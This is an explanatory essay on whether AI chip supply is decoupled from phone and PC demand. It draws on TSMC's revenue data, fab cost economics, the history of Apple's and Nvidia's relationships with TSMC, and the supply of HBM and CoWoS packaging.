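# Will AI compute supply decouple from consumer electronics demand?

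## What would it mean for AI compute to be independent of phones and PCs?

AI compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, data-centre chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Nvidia and Google own no chip factories and buy from the same few manufacturers that supply phone and PC makers. For decades, phone and PC sales paid for each new generation of factory. AI is now the chip industry's main source of growth, and phone and PC makers are losing factory capacity and memory to it.

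Forecasters want to know whether a fall in phone sales would still slow the growth of AI compute. Governments that hope to control AI through its chip supply want to know how much their rules would also affect ordinary electronics. Both answers depend on whether AI chips and phone chips share factories, which varies by production step.

### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's B300 accelerator made up 63% of the company's AI chip sales by late 2025, according to *Methodology*, an explanation of how the research group Epoch AI estimates chip production. The B300 starts as a design file, as do phone chips from Apple and other companies, and no factory is involved at that stage.

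Nvidia sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry. A foundry makes chips that other firms have designed. TSMC reported that in 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers and sold none under its own name.

TSMC makes the B300's processor on a version of N5, one of its nodes, or generations of chipmaking process. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area or does the same work with less power. N3 and N2 came after N5, and A16 and A14 are next. "Leading edge" means the newest nodes in volume production, which in late 2026 are N3 and N2. TSMC sells the N5, N3 and N2 families to phone makers as well as to designers of accelerators, PC processors and server chips, so AI and consumer chips share factories at this step.

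AI chips and consumer chips also share the machines inside the factory. The factory builds each chip's circuit in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, using light to project each layer's pattern onto the surface. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. One recent model patterns 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. Memory makers buy these machines too. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* puts ASML's 2025 sales of all its lithography systems at €16.1 billion to makers of logic chips (processors) and €8.4 billion to makers of memory.

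TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual chips. Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects can occur anywhere on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Suppose they fall at random, at a hypothetical average of 0.08 per square centimetre. The share of dies with no defect is then e^(−0.08A), where A is the die's area in square centimetres. That gives 92% for a die of one square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, and 53% for one of eight, roughly the size of the largest accelerator dies. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, falling as dies get larger.

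The B300 needs memory that can keep up with its processor, so it carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM dies placed right beside the processor. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers. The three companies that make HBM, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are also the main suppliers of DRAM for phones and PCs, and the dies in an HBM stack come from DRAM wafers made in their memory factories. Almost nobody except AI chip designers buys the finished stacks, but the factory space used to make them could also make memory for phones. Some HBM also uses TSMC's capacity. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei listed HBM base dies, which sit at the bottom of the stack, among the products that use N3.

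AI chips and advanced phone chips use different packaging. TSMC joins an AI processor to its memory using chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that allows far denser connections than a normal circuit board. If this step fails, both the processor and its memory are scrapped. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, where control of a few suppliers gives control of everything downstream, puts TSMC's share of this kind of advanced packaging at about 90%. Advanced phones use a different TSMC method, InFO, whose phone version combines the processor and DRAM in one package. Phone makers therefore have little claim on CoWoS lines, and TSMC can expand those lines for AI customers alone. According to Epoch AI, monthly CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000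 a year later.

The accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished. Other companies then mount it on a board, put the boards into server racks and install the racks in a data centre. Phones are assembled elsewhere, but the chip supply still overlaps at this stage, because the racks also hold central processors (CPUs) and networking chips. TSMC makes many of those on the same node families as phone and PC processors.

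Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. They used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers (the N5 and N3 families), and Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than the four together. The wafer figure understates AI's total use because it leaves out the CPUs and networking chips in the same racks. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the four designers' share of wafers to rise as new accelerators, such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to N3.

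### Why a chip factory needs volume

Small factories are expensive because most of the cost of an advanced chip comes before the first one is made. This is a large part of why sharing a factory matters.

A new node begins with process research, and TSMC spent NT$246 billion (about US$8 billion) on research and development in 2025. The foundry then needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to reach mass production, TSMC's C.C. Wei says, according to Focus Taiwan. Including the research, a node such as A14 takes five to seven years from development to high volume, he told investors in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Nobody knows that far ahead how many phones or accelerators people will want, so foundries prize an anchor customer, a buyer with orders large, early and predictable enough to justify building for a new node.

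TSMC spends more on factories and equipment than on research. This capital expenditure (capex) was NT$1,272 billion in 2025, or about US$41 billion, and the 2026 budget is US$60–64 billion. Accountants spread the price of a machine over its useful life and charge part of it each year as depreciation, even if the machine is idle. TSMC's depreciation in 2025 was NT$680 billion, and its total cost of revenue, the cost of making what it sold, was NT$1,528 billion. A small part of the depreciation is for laboratories and offices, but as a rough estimate, a little over two-fifths of the cost of production would hardly change if orders fell.

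A hypothetical chip factory has a building and machines that cost $20 billion, written off evenly over five years at $4 billion a year. Research on its process node adds $2 billion a year. Silicon, chemicals and power cost $3,000 per wafer, and the factory can make 600,000 wafers a year. The cost of each wafer is therefore $6 billion divided by the number made that year, plus $3,000.

| Wafers made in a year | Share of capacity | Fixed cost per wafer | Total cost per wafer |
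|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 100% | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| 450,000 | 75% | $13,333 | $16,333 |
| 300,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $23,000 |
| 150,000 | 25% | $40,000 | $43,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate for the price of an N3 wafer is $20,000. At that price, the hypothetical factory breaks even at about 353,000 wafers, or 59% of capacity. Profits rise quickly above that volume.

Now suppose phone makers order 300,000 wafers and AI companies order the other 300,000. Each wafer costs $13,000 to make. Without the phone orders, the AI companies' wafers would cost $23,000 each, more than the market price, and the owner might never have built the factory. AI compute therefore depends directly on phone orders. If AI orders grow to 600,000, they fill the factory on their own. The two groups then compete for the same wafers, because a phone maker can get some only if an AI company gets fewer.

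A second identical factory doubles the cost of buildings and machines, but the research is already paid for, so the cost per wafer falls from $13,000 with one full factory to $11,333 with two. With ten, it falls only to $10,000. A market big enough to fill several factories therefore gains little from having another market alongside it, mainly because the two can share research costs, while a market that can fill only half a factory gains a great deal.

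TSMC's accounts show the same pressures. The company expected the start-up of N2 to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026, and said fuller factories were one reason the margin had risen in the second quarter. N3 went into volume production in late 2022, but TSMC did not expect its margin to reach the company average of about 66% until the second half of 2026. The finance chief said margins are "generally very high" once the machines on a node are fully written off. A node therefore earns its highest margins late in its life, which makes customers who keep buying chips made on older nodes valuable too.

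### Four links between the markets

The markets for AI compute and consumer electronics are linked by money, learning, capacity and shocks, so "decoupling" can mean at least four things, and one can happen without the others. AI companies might pay for every new factory and still rely on phone chips to get a new process working. Or they might not need phone chips at all, but still take wafers that phone makers need.

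AI compute would be financially independent of phones and PCs if AI orders for a new node could cover its research, buildings and machines without phone and PC orders. Apple's phone orders once funded TSMC's factories and research. Comparing each node's revenue by product with the node's cost would show whether AI orders could now do the same alone. A foundry that kept committing money to new factories while expecting phone and PC orders to stay flat or shrink would also be good evidence, though less direct. People usually quote the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from "high-performance computing" (HPC), which was 66% in the second quarter of 2026, but this is weaker evidence than either because the category includes PCs, tablets and game consoles as well as AI servers.

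Independence in learning depends on whose chips are made first on a new process. Early yields are poor, and engineers improve them by running large numbers of wafers and tracing what went wrong. If phone chips supply those wafers, later accelerators are made on a process that already works. Evidence of independence would be a node on which accelerators reached high volume at acceptable yields before any phone chip did. The node would also have to be substantially different from earlier nodes used for phone chips. A16, for instance, is aimed at HPC, but TSMC built it on the process technology and design rules of N2, whose early demand comes from phones as well as AI. Even if an accelerator were the first chip made on A16, it would still benefit from whatever TSMC's engineers had learned from making phone chips on N2.

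AI compute would be independent of phones and PCs in capacity if orders from one market could not take supply from the other. Using different process nodes does not ensure this, because manufacturers can move equipment between nodes. TSMC is converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers, and it shifts capacity among N7, N5 and N3 as demand changes, so demand for accelerators on N3 can reduce the supply of products on N5. Independence would require separate production lines, for both memory and logic, that their owners could not convert at reasonable cost. A surge in AI orders would then barely change phone makers' wafer prices, memory prices and delivery times. As long as the two markets share capacity, some growth in AI chip output will be share shift, meaning that it comes from capacity taken from other products rather than from new factories. Epoch AI judged that in 2024 and 2025 accelerator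 designers short of logic wafers could more easily outbid other customers than wait for new capacity. Forecasters have to watch for share shift because there is a limit to how much capacity can be taken from phones.

Finally, independence would mean that a slump in one market doesn't cut supply to the other. A slump in phone orders can raise AI supply at first but lower it later. If phone orders collapse while AI companies are queuing for wafers, those companies get more chips within months. If nobody is queuing, the factory runs part-empty, each wafer costs more to make, and the owner may put off the next factory, which reduces AI supply years later. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* warned that the company may shut down some lines when demand falls and might not restore the capacity in time if demand came back quickly. TSMC also says that serving many different markets smooths out swings in demand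 and keeps its factories busy, which is a reason to expect the link between these markets to be hard to break.

Only a slump in phone and PC sales can show whether AI compute is independent of them. If it is, foundries would keep their spending plans and their schedule for the next node after sales fell, and AI chip output would stay on its earlier path for several years, long enough for any cancelled factory to have reduced it. Testing whether phones and PCs are independent of AI would require a fall in AI orders during which phone makers still got new nodes on time and at prices they could afford. TSMC expected phone and PC shipments to fall in 2026, so evidence on the first question is starting to come in, but there is none yet on the second because AI orders have not slumped.

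## How did phones and PCs come to pay for the most advanced chip factories?

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a new American chipmaker, for a chip to run one of its calculators. Intel instead designed the 4004, a processor that could do many jobs depending on its software, and built it for Busicom in 1971. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, treat that choice as the start of a cycle that paid for decades of better chips. Because a programmable chip can go into any machine that needs computing, its sales aren't limited to those of one calculator, and each new use adds to the sales that pay for the next version.

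The PC became the most important of those uses. PC sales grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010, and by 2018 people were using more than two billion PCs. Intel designed its own processors and made them in its own factories, so money from PC sales went directly into its next manufacturing process. The company spent $25 billion on factories, equipment and research in 2017, almost 40% of its revenue, and $183 billion over about a decade. Data centres also bought Intel processors, so PC sales funded only part of this spending.

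### The rising cost of a factory

Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, worried about the cost of chip factories long before AI was a factor. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) told lithography engineers that a piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel opened in 1968, and that he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. Wafers had sixteen times the area by then, but the tools processed no more of them per hour. The plants under construction in 1995 would cost over $2 billion each, and he expected work on the first $3 billion plant to begin by 1998.

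Chipmakers call this pattern Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, gives it as a doubling in the cost of chipmaking tools every four years, and others apply it to whole factories. It is a rule of thumb. Moore's two prices imply a faster doubling, about every three years. Thompson and Spanuth found a slower one, with the cost of a leading-edge factory rising 11% a year over 25 years, which doubles it every six or seven years.

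The cost of a leading-edge chip factory, including the development of each new process, grew by about 13% a year, while the chip industry's revenue grew by about 5% a year between 1996 and 2016. At those rates, the cost doubles as a share of industry revenue roughly every nine years. Moore had noticed that the industry could not solve this problem by growing faster. Chips made up about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and, on the trend of the time, would have reached 10% by 2025, which he did not believe would happen. He had come to think that money would determine how fast the technology advanced.

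For a while the industry could cover its rising costs because companies dropped out, which let the survivors spread their costs over a larger share of the market. In 2002–03, 25 manufacturers had a leading-edge factory. By 2014–16 only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries did, and GlobalFoundries soon gave up on the next node. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that if the manufacturers had all been the same size, each one's market share would have grown by about 14% a year. Together with the growth of the market itself, that was more than enough to cover costs rising at 13%. But consolidation could not continue for long with only three or four companies left.

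Research at ASML, which makes lithography machines, cost so much that the three biggest chipmakers helped pay for it. In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to fund work on EUV and on machines for 450-millimetre wafers, and to buy shares in the company (ASML, 2012). Intel promised €829 million for research over five years. TSMC and Samsung joined in August. According to ASML, TSMC's Shang-yi Chiang said the company joined because it needed to control the "escalating wafer manufacturing cost". Samsung promised €276 million for research, which leaves about the same amount for TSMC out of the final total of €1.38 billion that ASML announced.

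The programme paid for less EUV research than its size suggests. The three companies bought 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion, but ASML passed all of that cash on to its other shareholders. Of Intel's research money, €553 million was for 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted, and only €277 million was for EUV. Still, ASML said the results would be available to every chipmaker without restrictions. AI accelerators were a negligible market in 2012, and the three companies earned their money from PCs, phones, servers and other electronics. AI companies later benefited from EUV machines that sales of those products had helped to fund.

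### A theory of who pays

Thompson and Spanuth took the idea of a general-purpose technology, one with so many possible uses that its market can keep growing for decades, from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Early buyers of computers, such as the military, paid high prices. Chipmakers invested the money in faster and cheaper processors, more people found a use for them, and the extra sales paid for further improvements.

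The cycle can also run in reverse. If processors improve more slowly, people replace their computers less often, and some users switch to specialised chips that do fewer things but do them faster. That leaves fewer customers to pay for better general-purpose processors, so these improve even more slowly.

To work out when a user should switch, Thompson and Spanuth compare one specialised chip with the series of general-purpose chips that the same money would buy over *T* years. If general-purpose chips improve at a continuous rate *r*, the specialised chip is the better buy when

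*S* ≥ (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*),

where *S* is its speed relative to the first general-purpose chip. The right-hand side is the average speed of the whole series, measured on the same scale.

Suppose a specialised chip costs $30 million to design and $50 to make, and the designer sells 81,000. Each chip then costs about $420, including $370 for the design. A general-purpose chip costs $100 and lasts four years, so $420 buys nearly 17 years of general-purpose computing. General-purpose chips improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004. At that rate, their average speed over 17 years would be about 110 times the starting speed, which hardly any specialised chip could match. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the average would be only about double the starting speed, so a specialised chip that is twice as fast would break even.

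| Speed of the specialised chip | Chips needed when general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

These thresholds are rough. The figure of 15,000 comes from comparing one specialised chip with 82 years of general-purpose ones, and nobody uses a chip for that long. The trend is more reliable than the numbers. As general-purpose chips improved more slowly, much smaller groups of users could justify a specialised chip.

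The theory also led Thompson and Spanuth to predict that only important commercial users, such as data centres, would be likely to pay for the last gains from smaller transistors, which they expected to be expensive. That prediction has held up well. They also expected specialised chips to often use older nodes to save money, which is partly true of AI accelerators such as the B300, which is still made on a version of N5.

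Their forecast for the nodes themselves was too pessimistic. They projected that, if trends continued, leading-edge production would support only one manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032, and one new factory per node would cost as much each year as the whole industry earned. They thought manufacturers would have to slow down dramatically before that happened. Many of the people they interviewed doubted that it would be worth going beyond 7nm, the node before N5. TSMC has since brought N5, N3 and N2 into production, and Intel and Samsung are still developing advanced processes.

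One reason may be that the theory fits Intel better than a foundry. Intel had to fill its factories mostly with one family of general-purpose processors, so it lost a sale when a customer switched to a specialised chip. TSMC can make both kinds of chip, often on the same machines. Specialisation therefore split the market for chip designs more than it split the market for advanced wafers. For example, much of the circuitry on a phone chip is specialised, as the later version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* points out, yet phone chips replaced PC processors as the product that filled new factories.

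### How Apple became TSMC's anchor customer

Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, turned down the chance to make the iPhone's processor before Apple had introduced the phone. In an interview reported by Engadget (2013), he recalled that Apple would not pay "a nickel more" than a price that was below Intel's expected cost, and he did not think volume could make up the difference. In hindsight, he said, the cost forecast was wrong and "the volume was 100x what anyone thought". The two errors may have been connected, since higher volume lowers the cost of each chip.

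Samsung made the processors for the early iPhones. By 2010 Apple was designing its own, starting with the A4, but Samsung still manufactured them. Samsung had also begun selling smartphones, and Apple wanted a manufacturer that was not a competitor.

In November 2010 Terry Gou, the head of the iPhone assembler Foxconn, brought Apple's Jeff Williams to dinner at the home of TSMC's founder, Morris Chang. Chang, whose wife is Gou's cousin, described the dinner in a 2025 interview with the podcast Acquired. Gou also sat in on some of the early negotiations, according to Fortune's *How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner* (2023).

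Williams wanted TSMC to make Apple's chips and said Apple would allow it a 40% gross margin, less than the roughly 45% it was already earning. He also wanted a 20nm process. TSMC then named its processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. It was about to start production at 28nm and planned to go straight to 16nm. Its engineers could not develop two processes at once, so developing 20nm would delay 16nm.

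Volume was also a problem, because foundries normally increase production on a new process gradually, while Apple needs millions of processors for a phone that launches on a fixed date. Williams later said that Apple wanted leading-edge technology at the volumes of an established process, and that there could be no backup plan, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Jeff Williams Speaks About Artificial Intelligence and More* (2017).

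Chang agreed to supply half of what Apple had asked for, which still meant borrowing billions of dollars. Williams suggested that TSMC stop paying its dividend, but Chang refused because about a third of the shareholders cared a great deal about it and he expected the share price to collapse.

In February 2011 Apple's Jeff Williams called to pause the talks with TSMC for two months, because Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, had asked Apple to consider Intel. A month later TSMC's Morris Chang went to see Tim Cook, soon to be Apple's chief executive, who told him not to worry and said, "Intel just does not know how to be a foundry." Apple later turned down Intel, which had itself refused Apple's business earlier. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates Intel's refusal to between 2010 and 2014, but Otellini's own account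 puts it before the iPhone came out in 2007.

TSMC spent $9 billion and had 6,000 people working around the clock to get a factory in Tainan running in 11 months, Williams said in a speech that Taipei Times (2017) reported. SemiAnalysis rounds the figure to $10 billion, while Chang recalls tens of billions. Chang's figure probably includes later spending, since Williams put TSMC's investment at $25 billion by 2017. The A8, the first Apple processor made on the new 20nm process, came out in 2014.

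TSMC nearly lost Apple's next order because of the detour. Samsung had lost the 20nm work, so it was free to move straight to its own version of the next node, and Apple gave it the first orders. Chang was shocked, because he had expected to convert 80–90% of the 20nm equipment to 16nm and keep using it for Apple. Williams flew to Taiwan and promised that Apple would buy from TSMC as soon as its process was ready, which took about six more months. Chang says that TSMC ended up with most of Apple's orders at 16nm, while SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung had more than 60% of them in 2015. Both can be right if TSMC caught up later. By 2017 TSMC was the only maker of the processors in Apple's newest phones and tablets.

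### How much did Apple pay?

SemiAnalysis estimates that Apple's yearly spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, while its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 9% to a peak of 25% and then fell to 20%. It also estimates that Apple took more than half of the early output of every new node from 20nm until N2, and nearly all of it in some cases. These estimates come from a private model of the industry. The precise figures deserve some caution, because the article gives two different numbers for smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue in early 2020 (46% and 49%) and two for TSMC's 2025 revenue from CoWoS packaging ($8.4 billion and $9.6 billion).

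TSMC's annual reports give its largest customer's share of revenue but not the customer's name. The share was 16% in 2015, 17% in 2016 and 22% in 2017. A later report gives 23% for 2017, 22% for 2018 and 23% for 2019. The second-largest customer's share was below 10% until 2019, when it reached 14%. Industry sources told DIGITIMES that Apple was the largest client, with more than 20% of wafer revenue, so the estimates of Apple's overall share look about right for those years. The reports don't break each node down by customer, so the claim that Apple took most of each new node rests on SemiAnalysis's model.

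The same reports show that all of TSMC's revenue growth in 2017 came from its largest customer. Total revenue rose from NT$948 billion in 2016 to NT$977 billion in 2017. The largest customer's share rose from 17% to 22%, so its payments grew from about NT$161 billion to about NT$215 billion (roughly US$7 billion). Revenue from all other customers fell by about 3%, from NT$787 billion to NT$762 billion.

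But Apple could not have paid for the new factories by itself. The US$7 billion was much less than the US$10.8 billion that TSMC budgeted for capital spending that year, and part of it had to cover the cost of making the chips.

### What could TSMC have built without Apple?

SemiAnalysis argues that without the iPhone, TSMC could not have afforded the research that put it ahead of Intel and Samsung. As evidence, it cites TSMC's capex, which rose from an average of $2.4 billion a year in 2005–2009 to about $24.5 billion a year in 2019–2022. But Apple was not the reason for the first big jump, to $5.9 billion in 2010. Chang had decided, over the objections of several directors, to build a lot of 28nm capacity because his engineers and market forecasters expected it to sell unusually well. "We didn't include Apple in our 28 planning," he told Acquired.

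The 28nm node then did very well, largely because smartphone sales were growing fast. Chang says he hadn't foreseen that. Sales of chips for many companies' phones were funding TSMC's factories before it made any processors for Apple, and they continued to do so afterwards. In 2017, 59% of TSMC's revenue came from communications products, which include phone chips for all its customers as well as network equipment. That was well over twice the share from its largest customer. Another 10% came from computers and 8% from consumer products. Some of the demand had little to do with phones or PCs. Taipei Times (2018) attributed TSMC's record profit for 2017 to cryptocurrency mining machines as well as smartphones.

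The state mattered most at the beginning. Taiwan's government provided 48% of TSMC's initial $220 million and the Dutch electronics company Philips 27%, Chang said in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007). Without that money TSMC might not have existed, since raising so much in Taiwan was very difficult and few people thought the company had much of a chance. But $220 million is only about a fortieth of what the Tainan factory cost. By the 1990s TSMC was putting all its profits into new capacity. It also asked some customers for deposits, so that they would lose money if they backed out of large wafer orders.

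Borrowing let TSMC build before Apple had paid for anything, but TSMC could repay the debt only if customers bought enough chips. It limited that risk by accepting only half of Apple's order and by planning to reuse most of the equipment. Chang agreed that the deal was a bet on the whole company, but said he didn't think he "would lose".

TSMC would probably have reached 16nm sooner without the 20nm detour it made for Apple. It is less clear whether TSMC would have kept up the pace afterwards without Apple's orders. Chang had fixed the research budget at 8% of revenue to avoid arguing about it each year, so losing Apple, which provided more than a fifth of revenue, would have cut research by more than a fifth. The loss would have hurt new nodes most. If SemiAnalysis is right that Apple took more than half of each new node's early output, the factories would have run half-empty in their first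 months without it.

TSMC would probably have built 28nm and 16nm without Apple, though with less capacity at 16nm. The later nodes would probably have come more slowly. Apple's orders were large, and SemiAnalysis says TSMC knew about them three years ahead. That made it easier to build capacity for them than for the same number of wafers spread over dozens of smaller customers.

But people would still have bought iPhones. Samsung or Intel would have made the processors, and the money would have gone into their factories. SemiAnalysis thinks Intel's foundry business could have had more than $15 billion a year in guaranteed revenue if Apple had chosen it in 2014. Apple's choice strongly affected which company led the industry, but it had much less effect on whether phones would pay for the most advanced factories, because somebody had to make hundreds of millions of advanced phone chips every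 year.

### Gamers paid for the first AI chips

Consumers also paid for the development of the processor that AI researchers later adopted. Nvidia started in 1993 by designing graphics chips for PCs, and its main market was people who played video games. A graphics processor (GPU) has to compute the colours of millions of pixels at once, so it does many simple calculations in parallel. A typical GPU runs at about a third of the frequency of a CPU but performs about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel.

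Graphics cards were helping to fill TSMC's factories, with unusually large dies, well before anyone bought them for AI. In a 2007 conversation with Chang at the Computer History Museum, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalled that the company had revenue of $27 million in 1997. Nvidia began working with TSMC the following year, and by 2007 it had revenue of about $5 billion and had bought more than $6 billion of wafers from TSMC. When Chang visited to ask how many wafers Nvidia would need, Huang would explain that its dies were going to get bigger every year.

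In 2007 Nvidia also released CUDA, which lets programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. There was hardly any market for that yet, so the graphics business had to pay for CUDA's development. Gaming was the largest part of that business, but Nvidia also sold chips for professional workstations, and a company's accounts don't show which customers' money paid for which engineers. Gamers therefore probably paid for most of CUDA, but not necessarily all of it.

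Thompson and Spanuth's model helps explain why this mattered for AI. At the slower rate of progress after 2008, a new chip that was 10 to 100 times as fast as a CPU still needed between 15,000 and 27,000 sales to be worth designing. The early deep-learning researchers were a small group with no good way to place such an order together, but they could rewrite their programs for a chip that gamers had already paid for. By 2017 Nvidia estimated that a GPU ran AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, at least 35 times as fast as a CPU.

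Gaming still brought Nvidia more revenue than data centres for years after that. Its annual data-centre sales first exceeded its gaming sales in the financial year that ended in January 2023.

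## Who pays for the most advanced chip factories now?

Smartphone chips brought in 53% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2020). In the third quarter of 2026, they brought in 21%, while high-performance computing (HPC), the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 68%.

Other companies also have advanced factories, but TSMC has accounted for most of the industry's recent growth. TSMC estimates that the "Foundry 2.0" market, its term for all chip manufacturing except memory, plus packaging, testing and related work, grew 16% in 2025 to $305 billion. That is an increase of about $42 billion, while TSMC's own revenue grew by about $32 billion.

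### TSMC's revenue by product

TSMC began to report its revenue by "platform", or type of end product, in 2019.

| Period | Smartphones | HPC |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45% | 33% |
| 2019 | 49% | 30% |
| 2020 | 48% | 33% |
| 2024 | about 34% | about 52% |
| 2025 | 29% | 58% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22% | 66% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | 68% |

The 2024 shares are estimates based on 2025 growth rates of 48% for HPC and 11% for smartphones, from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

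Smartphone chips' share of TSMC's revenue fell, but until recently the revenue from them was still growing. TSMC earned NT$466 billion from smartphone chips in 2018 and about NT$1,105 billion in 2025. HPC revenue rose from NT$342 billion to about NT$2,209 billion over the same period. HPC accounted for about two-thirds of TSMC's revenue growth over those seven years, and smartphones for almost a quarter.

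TSMC's phone revenue stopped growing in 2026. The company reported total revenue of $33.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025), with 57% from high-performance computing (HPC) and 30% from smartphones, according to Zacks' *Taiwan Semiconductor's Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise Y/Y* (2025). A year later, total revenue was $46.7 billion, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese translation of TSMC's October 2026 call with investors. Multiplying the totals by the shares gives the revenue from each kind of product.

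| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | $18.9 billion | $31.8 billion | +$12.9 billion |
| Smartphones | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Everything else | $4.3 billion | $5.1 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Total | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion | +$13.6 billion |

High-performance computing (HPC) supplied about 95% of TSMC's revenue growth, though the figure could be anywhere from 92% to 98% because TSMC rounds its revenue shares to whole percentages. Growth has to be measured between the same quarters of two years because phone orders are seasonal. Phone orders brought in about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

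Phone makers may be buying fewer wafers even though phone revenue is flat, because some phone chips are moving to N2, where each wafer costs more.

### How much of HPC is AI?

HPC covers chips for servers, PCs, tablets, game consoles, gaming graphics cards, networking equipment and mobile base stations. Apple's Mac chips count as HPC and its iPhone chips as smartphones, so its orders appear under both headings.

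HPC already made up a third of TSMC's revenue in 2018, when AI accelerators were still a small business. When TSMC switched to the new headings, it explained that the category included almost all of what it had called "computer" revenue and about a fifth of "communication" revenue.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of the company's 2025 revenue. If that means 17–19%, accelerators brought in $21–23 billion of TSMC's $122 billion. The rest of high-performance computing (HPC) then brought in $48–50 billion, which is about 40% of total revenue and roughly two-thirds of HPC revenue.

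TSMC's figure for accelerators leaves out some of what AI companies buy. Its largest customer, almost certainly Nvidia, provided 19% of revenue in 2025, as much as all accelerators did. But TSMC also made accelerators for Google, AMD and Amazon, so a substantial part of Nvidia's spending must have gone on chips that TSMC counts elsewhere, such as chips for gamers' graphics cards and the CPUs and networking chips that share racks with accelerators.

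TSMC doesn't say how the remaining 40% divides between PCs, ordinary servers and AI data centres, but a rough estimate is possible. HPC revenue was NT$316 billion in 2019, and smartphone revenue slightly more than doubled between then and 2025. If almost none of the 2019 HPC revenue came from AI, and this older business grew as fast as smartphone revenue, it would have reached about NT$670 billion in 2025, or 17–18% of TSMC's revenue that year.

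That leaves more than a fifth of revenue in neither group. Some of it came from CPUs and networking chips for AI data centres. Some came from chips unrelated to AI, such as Mac processors, which Apple began switching from Intel's to ones made by TSMC in 2020. AI's full share of TSMC's 2025 revenue was therefore at least 17% and probably no more than about 40%. Using the HPC share of 58% as a measure of AI overstates it considerably.

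TSMC's HPC revenue is a better guide to the growth of AI demand than to its size, because it also includes chips for ordinary computers. In the third quarter it was 68% higher than a year before. Ordinary computers cannot explain much of that increase, since TSMC expected PC shipments to fall in 2026 and server shipments to rise by a low-teens percentage.

Accelerators can't easily explain the whole $12.9 billion increase either. At 18% of revenue, they would have brought in about $6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and that figure would have had to triple in a year to supply the full increase. In January TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by an average of mid-to-high fifties per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. Wei said in July that growth was now stronger than that, but he gave no new number. He has also named CPUs, which AI agents use heavily, and networking chips as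 sources of AI demand.

### Can AI cover the cost by itself?

TSMC spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue from everything except high-performance computing (HPC) was $15 billion. Over a third of TSMC's revenue goes to running costs and taxes, so what remained of that $15 billion could not have paid for the expansion.

Capex is more usefully compared with the cash that TSMC has left after paying for materials, wages, power, research and taxes. In the third quarter, TSMC's operations generated about NT$920 billion in cash, and it spent NT$443 billion, or 48% of that, on capex. If each kind of product generates cash in proportion to its revenue, any group of products with at least 48% of revenue could pay for all the new factories. HPC, with 68%, could do so and have cash left over, while smartphones, with 21%, would cover less than half the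 cost.

For AI to reach 48% of TSMC's revenue, it would have to bring in about $22.5 billion a quarter, or 71% of HPC revenue. Accelerators brought in about $6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If all of HPC's growth since then came from AI, AI revenue would be $18.9 billion, which is $3.6 billion short. The rest would have to come from CPUs and networking chips that TSMC was already selling for AI data centres a year earlier. That is plausible, since it would be a little over a quarter of HPC's non-accelerator revenue at that time.

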